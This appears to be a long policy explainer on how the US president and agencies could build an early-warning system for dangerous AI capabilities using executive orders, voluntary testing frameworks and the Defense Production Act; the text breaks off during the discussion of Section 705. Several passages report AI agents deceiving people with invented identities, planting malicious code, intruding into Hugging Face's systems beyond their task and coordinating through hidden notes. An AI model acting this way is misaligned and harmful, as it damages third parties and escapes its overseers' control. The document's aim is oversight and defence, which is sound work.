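# What the US president and agencies can do without new legislation to build an early-warning system for AI-powered threats

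## What an AI early-warning system does and what a president can order alone

An early-warning system for artificial intelligence (AI) passes information about a dangerous AI capability from whoever finds it to the people who can defend against it, before many others know about it or can use it. Such capabilities are usually "dual-use". For example, a model that can break into computer networks unaided threatens hospitals and power companies, but it can also find security flaws in their systems early enough for engineers to fix them.

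The best-known American design is the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote it in 2024 as the short version of a longer research report. They asked Congress to create and fund a reporting office and to require developers to report. Congress has passed no such law. How much of the design a president and the federal agencies can build without such a law depends on what each part requires.

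### Why defenders need lead time

A developer learns what a new model can do by testing it, often before training is finished, and the results can surprise the people running the tests. At first, only they know about a new capability and attackers have no model that has it, but neither obstacle lasts. An employee may talk about the capability, or a researcher may post a demonstration online. A thief may copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the company may publish them itself. Even if none of this happens, a rival will probably train an equally capable model later, and more cheaply.

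Defenders need advance warning because repairs are slow. In a November letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators wrote that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months. They cited PHP, software behind millions of websites, in which AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in October. Governments and companies shut down their sites while they patched the software.

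When Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote, they saw no immediate concern in the most advanced models then available. They wanted a small "fire alarm" in place before an emergency, which the government could later expand into continuous monitoring. That changed in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cyber skills, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) describe an administration struggling to settle its policy after those warnings, and they expect later risks to be harder to handle ad hoc. By June an international alliance of intelligence agencies was warning that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business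 defenses in months, not years*.

### How a warning travels

The researchers divide the work among finders, coordinators and defenders. Finders are the first to notice the capability. They may be company staff, government testers, outside specialists a company hires to attack its model, or independent security researchers. A coordinator receives their reports, sorts them by subject and urgency, and forwards them. Defenders, who can act on the threat, include government agencies, companies that rent out computing power, firms that make DNA to order, and the AI developers themselves, who can restrict access to a model overnight.

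The pattern comes from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The analogy works well for the private notice and the order of steps, but less well for the fix. A software maker can patch a flaw, but nobody can remove a capability from models that other developers have yet to train, so defenders have to strengthen the targets instead.

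The Federation of American Scientists memo illustrates the route with a story. Staff at an AI company find that a model they are developing can detect and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems with no human help. They worry that someone could use it to attack critical infrastructure, so they report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator processes the report and passes it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA runs its own check and confirms that the model can find particular kinds of weakness in some older systems. It then arranges a priority contract with the developer and the infrastructure operators, under which the model regularly searches those systems and the operators patch what it finds.

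In the longer report's version of the story, CISA also alerts the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, and the developer tightens its security against theft. A year later, a hostile state has a similarly capable model and attacks with it, but achieves very little because the operators have already fixed the vulnerabilities.

Each step in this scenario depends on something that may be missing in practice. The company has to choose to tell someone, a coordinator has to exist, and CISA needs money for the contract and staff who can test one of the most capable models in the world.

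In a companion scenario about biology, academic researchers outside the company test an AI biological design tool before its release. They discover that, with extra software and further training, it produces plausible designs for dangerous viruses. Some of the designs would pass the screening at DNA-synthesis firms, which mostly looks for resemblance to known pathogens. The researchers tell the developer, or report to the coordinator as whistleblowers if the developer keeps quiet. Government laboratories confirm the finding by experiment, and agencies and synthesis firms start work on a better screening method. They have six to twelve months before a much wider set of people could build a similar tool. Early notice matters more here than in the cyber case because no patch exists and the defence consists mainly of research.

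### What a report holds and who acts on it

A report in this design identifies the developer and the model and marks how sensitive the information is. Its core is a full account of the dual-use tests that the developer ran during training and before release, including the results, the scale of the effort and the parties involved. It describes the safeguards in place or planned, including the incident response plan. It also covers how much computing power the developer used for the model, for how long, on which chips, where, and from which provider.

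The researchers exclude the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques from reports. These are commercial secrets that a thief would look for in order to build a competing model. Some information in the reports, such as testers' names, would go no further than the coordinator or the lead agency.

Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) would have to report. In 2024, that threshold roughly separated existing models from the next generation. The researchers expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies. They estimated 100 to 1,000 reports a year, assuming roughly quarterly tests of several capabilities and including reports from whistleblowers and outsiders.

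The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, so the researchers wanted someone to have legal authority to change it. It might drop to 10^25 if better algorithms or added software let smaller models do more, or rise to 10^27 if models at the threshold turned out to pose too little danger. Anyone could still report voluntarily on a model of any size, which matters for specialised models such as the virus-design tool because they may need far less computing power.

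Once the coordinator has sorted a report, it goes to a standing working group of agencies, companies and civil-society experts. The researchers proposed six, covering:

- chemical weapons
- biological weapons
- cyber-offence
- radiological and nuclear weapons
- deception, persuasion and political manipulation
- model autonomy and loss of human control

The arrangement is modeled on infrastructure protection, where each sector has a lead department that knows it well, such as the Department of Energy for energy. With standing groups, the coordinator can alert every relevant agency in one message without having to work out whom to tell each time. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

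The table lists the main agencies, with the part that the researchers tentatively gave each.

| Agency | What it does | Part in the 2024 design |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Runs export controls and industrial surveys | Coordinator |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Develops technical standards; is not a regulator | Standard reports and severity categories |
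| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, formerly the US AI Safety Institute | Tests AI models | Expert advice to every group; interim lead where no other agency fits |
| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | Helps protect networks and infrastructure | Lead on cyber-offence and on deception |
| Department of Homeland Security | Handles domestic security and disaster preparedness | Lead on chemical weapons |
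| Department of Health and Human Services | Runs public health and medical research agencies | Lead on biological weapons |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, Energy Department | Maintains nuclear weapons and works against their spread | Lead on radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Treasury Department | Manages federal finances and helps protect the financial sector | Member of the cyber group |
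| National Security Agency (NSA), Pentagon | Gathers signals intelligence and protects classified networks | No named role |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies | No named role |

No existing department was a natural fit for handling model autonomy, so the longer report assigns it to a team in the coordinator's own office. The White House has since given AI tasks to each of the last three agencies in the table, which makes them more important in 2026 than the researchers foresaw.

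All of this concerns warning about capabilities, which differs from incident reporting because an incident report follows an event. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, described two such events from the summer of 2026. An Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to deceive a human. A swarm of OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and carried out more than 17,000 actions there. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible.

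A capability report would come sooner, when tests first showed that a model could do such things. Kraprayoon and colleagues also value incident reports, but they want defenders to be warned of the gravest harms before they happen. The two kinds of report can overlap, since the Hugging Face intrusion was an incident and also strong evidence of what the agents could do. Easterly would have the same officials examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities together, which seems more practical.

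### The steps that need no new law

The Federation of American Scientists memo lists two actions the executive branch could take without waiting for Congress. The president could task specific agencies with leading the working groups, by executive order or presidential directive. NIST could also work with AI developers, security researchers and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to standardise capability reports.

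Standardising would involve designing a form and agreeing on when a finding is serious enough to send to the government and when it calls for action. The parties could also produce an AI counterpart to the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which CISA uses for software flaws. That system sorts flaws by the decision they call for, from "track" through "attend" to "act", based on factors such as how easily an attacker could automate the exploit and how it would affect public well-being. The researchers prefer it to a numerical severity score because an official can see from the label what to do next. The standard would still have to define terms such as "high" to at least the order of magnitude, because one reader may take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

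Working groups can receive warnings and a standard form makes them readable, but neither gets anyone to send one. The researchers left the coordinating office and the duty to report to Congress.

That division is somewhat stricter than the law requires. A president can tell an agency to receive voluntary reports, much as he can tell it to lead a working group, if it has the staff and money. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a clearinghouse for software flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the work in a way that is closer to what the law allows. It has the executive branch act as a clearinghouse and work with industry on patching, and it leaves requirements to Congress.

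Easterly proposes going further with existing powers by creating a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. Its classified assessment would go to one White House official with authority to order more government testing and convene an emergency response. She argues that none of this needs a new agency or statute. She cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA ran during her tenure and in which fierce competitors shared sensitive threat information. This is good evidence that companies will come when the government convenes them, but weaker evidence that they will bring test results for unreleased products. The official could order testing of a company's private model only if the company agreed or a statute compelled it.

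Presidents can assign work to agencies with very little formal process. On October 4, 2026, Donald Trump announced in a social media post that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name follows an executive order from the previous week that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", a change the White House explained in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

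The task force adopted its charter on October 15, with 120 days to do its work. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. These areas overlap with those of the 2024 working groups, but a study with a deadline offers no way to receive a report next spring and act on it. In their November letter, the senators asked for something closer to a working group, urging the task force to convene developers, infrastructure operators, NIST, CISA and the national laboratories around cyber defence.

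### What an order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. A presidential directive serves the same purpose, and directives on security are often classified. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced a directive on AI in national security agencies. Executive orders and directives both bind agencies until a president withdraws them.

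A presidential order can compel a company or other private party only if it rests on authority that Congress has granted by statute or that the Constitution gives the president directly. If an order lacks that authority, a developer can refuse its demand for test results and face no legal penalty.

A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not provided, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law. An agency can put existing staff on a new task if the task fits the purposes of the agency's budget. If a president ordered the creation of the coordinating office that the researchers estimated would cost $8 million a year, the money would still have to come from funds Congress had appropriated.

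Statutes also limit orders that impose no requirements on anyone outside government. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees of outside advisers to meet in public and have a balanced membership, and it could apply to working groups that include AI companies. The researchers noted that the Department of Homeland Security can exempt its own committees, so groups housed there could discuss a dangerous capability in private.

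The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute gave Truman that power, and Congress had declined to grant it five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Later courts have relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done about the matter.

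A president's legal authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or implicitly. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act provides this authorisation for demanding information from AI developers, since Congress wrote it to let presidents require information from industry, but only within the limits of the statute's wording. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI safety, used the section to require regular reports on AI models, and Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that courts could strike down that use. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

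Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends on circumstances. An order telling BIS to open a desk for voluntary capability reports probably falls in this zone, because no statute creates or forbids such a desk. The uncertainty matters little here because the order takes nothing from anyone and companies are free not to report.

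A president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress, and Justice Jackson put Truman's seizure of the steel mills in that category. An order declaring AI companies immune from antitrust suits when they exchange capability reports would face the same objection, because Congress wrote the antitrust laws and gave private parties the right to sue under them. The researchers looked to legislation for that protection, or to a letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to act, which would still leave companies open to private suits.

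## The case for voluntary cooperation led by the White House

An executive order that only instructs officials and invites companies to cooperate avoids nearly all of these legal problems, because nobody outside government has to obey it. The Trump administration has built most of its AI security policy this way. When the White House announced a new order and an accord with industry on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

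The clearest argument for voluntary cooperation is speed. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to design a way to test new models before release. Officials announced both by early August. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse in late September.

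A voluntary scheme is also easy to change. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in the technology had helped make an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete. Officials can replace an outdated test or threshold in a voluntary scheme without a vote in Congress or the public consultation that agencies usually hold before writing binding rules.

Companies have their own reasons to take part. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers need some of that expertise to find out whether their models would help a weapons programme. Their staff may also be more willing to share an awkward, half-understood test result with an office that cannot fine them.

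Trump made a further argument after meeting AI executives in September, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models and praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Complexity is a good reason to want the developers' help, but a weaker reason to rely on them alone, since government testers had by then been examining frontier models for almost two years.

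### Testing before the June order

Those tests began under agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They looked at what each model could do in biology, cyber operations and software development.

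In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and told it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI remained industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

The agreements contribute to an early-warning system by letting testers outside the company look for threats in a model before its public release. However, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Giving testers access also does not determine which hospitals, utilities or agencies will hear about a worrying result.

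President Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI made the institute the main point of contact for developers and instructed it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before release. The NSA would run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The memorandum covered more kinds of threat than the 2026 order does, but it focused more on warning developers than on warning outside defenders.

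Trump left the 2024 memorandum in place when he revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but he ordered a review of policies that had come out of that order. In June 2026 he signed another memorandum in the same field, NSPM-11. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for protecting frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The 2024 memorandum may still have formal force, but it no longer describes how the government divides the work on cyber capabilities, because Executive Order 14409 assigns that work differently.

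The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to circulate intelligence on AI security threats among infrastructure operators. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already run similar centres to exchange news of attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI version, together with CAISI and the White House's national cyber director. The plan also recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Less than a year later, Trump ordered a clearinghouse that does part of the proposed centre's job, but he put the Treasury in charge.

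### Executive Order 14409 step by step

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns the design of the testing scheme to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The three departments had to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Judging models by their cyber capabilities improves on the 2024 design's computing-power threshold, because a model with strong hacking skills could qualify even if it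 was trained with little computing power.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the designation. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which could include infrastructure operators. The order provides for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections while the government has access.

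The order's period of up to 30 days comes before release to the partners, although many news reports describe it as coming before public release. Public release comes after that, so defenders could get more than a month in total. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply.

Officials with access to the model can run their own tests instead of trusting the developer's test results in a written report. The Congressional Research Service notes a drawback for companies, which may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and test results. Reports under the 2024 design would have left out architecture and training data.

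A separate part of the order creates the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury forms it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators join voluntarily. Members coordinate their scanning of software so they do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work. They also verify suspected flaws, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. Trump could go beyond voluntary coordination for civilian federal networks, so he told CISA to issue directives that agencies must follow.

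The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This reassures companies, but another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. Within weeks, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a line-by-line annotation of the order from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an abandoned draft that gave the government 90 days. Some industry officials called that too onerous for their release schedules. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly persuaded Trump to drop the draft at the last hour by warning that burdensome rules would slow the race with China. Michelle Nie, one of the annotators,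 thinks the 90 days were probably one of the points in dispute. If she is right, the administration gave up as much as two months of potential warning time to keep companies willing to cooperate.

### What officials have built

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed it at a closed White House meeting.

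Accounts of that meeting differ. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

Nolan's sources describe a framework for closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though one source said officials had defined neither term clearly. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Companies then don't have to hand over unfinished work, but defenders have less time. Under the 2024 design, reports would start during training, which could be months earlier.

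During the review, the submitted model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and employees would have limited use of it. Nolan takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would briefly restrict a developer's internal use of its model, a restriction the order does not mention.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are reportedly outside the framework. Two people at the meeting told Yicai that Trump's advisers had said the government would not seek voluntary tests of them for now. This omits some of the models that most need early notice, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. It also omits Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models come close to the American frontier, although a voluntary American scheme would have struggled to enlist them anyway. Smaller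 American developers told Nolan they worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

In August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led the work jointly with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In October, Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Clayton (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. CISA has no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). That omission is strange for a warning system, since CISA is the agency infrastructure operators are used to hearing from.

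The clearinghouse opened on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after its deadline. It coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw would want to know all of this before reporting it.

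It is harder to tell whether Gold Eagle has sped up any repairs. In August, experts called the government's promises for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In November, senators asked the task force to bring developers and infrastructure operators together. That was already Gold Eagle's job, which suggests the senators did not think it was doing it well enough.

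### Which warnings get through

The two scenarios in the Federation of American Scientists memo show where the order would work. In the cyber scenario, the company's staff could ask the government to assess their model. The NSA director would designate it, officials would test it, and selected infrastructure operators would use it to search their own systems. The clearinghouse would coordinate the patches. If the company comes forward, this process is close to what the researchers wanted.

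In the biology scenario, the virus-design tool would score zero on a cyber benchmark, so the NSA director would have no reason to designate it. The academics who tested the tool did not develop it, and the order gives them nowhere to report. The order also does not name the Department of Health and Human Services or the firms that make custom DNA. The academics could take their finding to CAISI, which works on biological risks, but CAISI would have to work out for itself whom to warn.

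| Role | Under Executive Order 14409 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Developers who submit a model; government testers; clearinghouse members who scan software | Outside researchers and whistleblowers with news of a dangerous capability |
| Coordinator | The departments running the framework, for models; the clearinghouse, for software flaws | One office that receives both kinds of warning |
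| Defender | Federal agencies, trusted partners and infrastructure operators | Health agencies, DNA-synthesis firms and anyone else needed against non-cyber threats |

Even for cyber threats, early access helps only defenders who can use it. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of advanced tools. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS doubts that these institutions can keep pace with the flaws that frontier models find, because many have barely caught up with the security practices of a decade ago.

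The order also omits loss of human control, and recent incidents make that gap look more serious than it might have in 2024. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests of two models, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the count does not measure how often they would do this in ordinary use. Still, the tests show that government testers can discover such behaviour when a company gives them access. A benchmark that measures only how well a model hacks could miss attacks on targets that nobody told it to attack.

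The order also provides for government access only when a developer plans to release a model. James Sanders of CNAS points out that companies use models internally for research and development, and that the order might encourage them to do this more. The Hugging Face intrusion involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's security researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The order would not prompt a developer to report such behaviour before it planned a release.

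### Narrow scope and secrecy

The order gives no explicit reason for covering only cyber threats. Its stated purpose is to protect computer systems without "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump signed it two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, when companies and officials had just seen the danger of cyber attacks demonstrated. A 30-day scheme also suits cyber threats better than biological ones, which have no quick fix.

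These are reasonable grounds for starting with cyber threats, but the law doesn't require the administration to stop there. Trump could issue another order adding a biological benchmark, using the same voluntary access. The task force's study of biosecurity and model control could give him reason to, though the task force has until mid-February 2027 to finish its work.

The order also does not explain why the benchmark is classified. Security is one plausible reason, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published list of tasks might give attackers ideas. Sanders agrees that evaluators often keep benchmark questions secret, but says they routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. He writes that a classified process gives officials more leeway over which models to cover and requires much greater trust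 that they are choosing appropriately.

The same argument does not apply to the framework, which officials have not classified. They have declined to publish it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

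Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, objects that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that members of Congress need the framework while they write laws on the same subject. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian control, wants the work done by an agency that people can see and question.

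The critics have the stronger argument on the framework. Officials could publish the procedure for submitting a model and the criteria for choosing trusted partners while keeping the test questions secret. Without that information, a small developer cannot tell whether the scheme covers its model, and a hospital cannot tell how to become a trusted partner.

### How voluntary the scheme is

Critics disagree about whether the scheme is too weak or too coercive. Chilukuri thinks it can work for a time, but he calls it untenable to let national security depend on the judgement and goodwill of a few companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a "de facto licensing regime" developing in private. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that it amounts to "soft compliance", because a company cannot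 realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

Events in 2026 give the second group some support. When Trump signed the order, the Pentagon was still listing Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company declined to make its models available for "all lawful purposes". The export order against Anthropic followed in June. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators complained to the White House that companies needed clear and transparent rules instead of changing, improvised instructions.

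This kind of pressure probably makes companies more likely to submit their models, which helps an early-warning system. But it weakens two of the arguments for the voluntary approach. A company that takes part out of fear may submit its model but say little about what worried its own testers. And if a company refuses and the government retaliates, the courts may have to settle the questions about legal power that the voluntary approach was supposed to avoid.

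In the September accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised independent audits and internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The accord covers loss-of-control risks, which the June order omits. However, its progress reports go to a committee of each company's board, so outside defenders would not see them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

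The tone had hardened by mid-October, when the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No statute backs the warning, so it carries no legal penalty.

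## The case for compulsory reports under existing laws

Supporters of compulsory reporting think a president could penalize companies that don't report, without new legislation. Existing laws let the government require information from companies, and Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the broadest of these. In 2024 the Commerce Department came close to using it to require regular reports from AI developers.

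Supporters of compulsory reports argue that voluntary schemes are weak because a developer whose tests turn up something alarming has the most to lose by reporting it. Officials may ask it to delay its model while rivals release theirs. Bullock (2024), a lawyer at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that voluntary commitments let each company choose what it shares and when. Bullock also expects the agency that collects compulsory reports to learn over time which questions are worth asking.

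A legal demand could cover models outside the administration's voluntary framework. Under Section 705, officials could question an American company that publishes its model weights, or one that keeps a powerful model for its own researchers, but they could not compel a developer in China to answer.

Compulsory reporting can also help companies that are willing to report. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* shields anyone who complies with an order under the Act from damages and penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that had promised secrecy to a customer or an outside testing firm could therefore hand over test results without fearing a lawsuit. Safety staff who wanted to report would also find it easier to persuade their managers.

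### What Section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets a president subsidise production needed for national defence and require suppliers to fill government orders first. To use these powers sensibly, officials need to know what industry can make, and Section 705 lets them collect that information.

The section lets a president require reports from "any person", which includes companies, inspect their premises and take their sworn testimony. He can do this by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". The information has to be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the Act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

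Congress has defined national defence broadly. The term covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Before officials send questions, they have to define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already holds adequate data. Because government testers now examine frontier models by agreement, a developer could reply that CAISI or the NSA already has its results, and the Commerce Department would have to explain what was missing.

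Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power. Executives would worry more about prison, or about a court order to answer a subpoena, because a judge can punish further refusal as contempt.

Companies can request confidential treatment for the information they report. Officials may then disclose it only if the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who leaks it faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to report. These rules should reassure developers, but they complicate a warning system because a coordinator would probably need a determination from the president or a delegate before forwarding a developer's confidential test results to a hospital.

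### From the 2023 order to the 2025 revocation

President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety.

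Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Kraprayoon and colleagues also used in their 2024 design. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The virus-design tool in the researchers' biology scenario might have exceeded that.

Biden's order also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The rule applied to any cluster that was in one data centre, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A model trained on such a cluster at full speed would reach the general threshold for models in less than twelve days.

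Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and explain how they protected them against theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Biden listed the dangers he wanted to hear about first:

- help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons
- discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- use of software to influence real or virtual events
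- self-replication

This list is much broader than the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 and covers nearly the same subjects as the working groups in the 2024 early-warning design.

BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs industrial surveys, sent a first survey to selected AI companies in January 2024. The government had run such surveys before. According to Bullock, it had mostly used Section 705 for one-off studies of defence-related industries, and BIS had already assessed the AI industry once, in 1994.

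In September 2024 BIS proposed a new kind of reporting duty, one with no end date. Every quarter, US companies would have to tell BIS if they planned to conduct a large enough training run, or to build or acquire a large computing cluster, within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the companies would have to answer within 30 days, and could send follow-up questions due within seven days.

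The questions would cover red-team results and the security of model weights, but BIS did not limit itself to those subjects. It could change its questions as models improved, so it would not need a new rule to ask about a new kind of danger.

Under the quarterly schedule, BIS would have learned of many training runs before they began, far earlier than under Executive Order 14409, but it could have learned of dangerous test results late. If a developer discovered a dangerous capability just after a quarterly deadline, it might have waited three months to submit the next notice and another month to answer follow-up questions. BIS could have fixed this by requiring a report within days of any result above a set severity, because Section 705 does not require reports to follow a fixed schedule.

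Bullock expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. The revocation removed Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department but did not change Section 705, so Trump or a later president could give a similar instruction at any time.

### Whether Section 705 covers AI safety tests

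Prominent Republican officials argued for months that Biden's 2023 order stretched the Act beyond its purpose. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, later told BIS that the Act was an emergency law that officials should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production.

Concern about peacetime surveys predates the debate over AI. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he complained that using Section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

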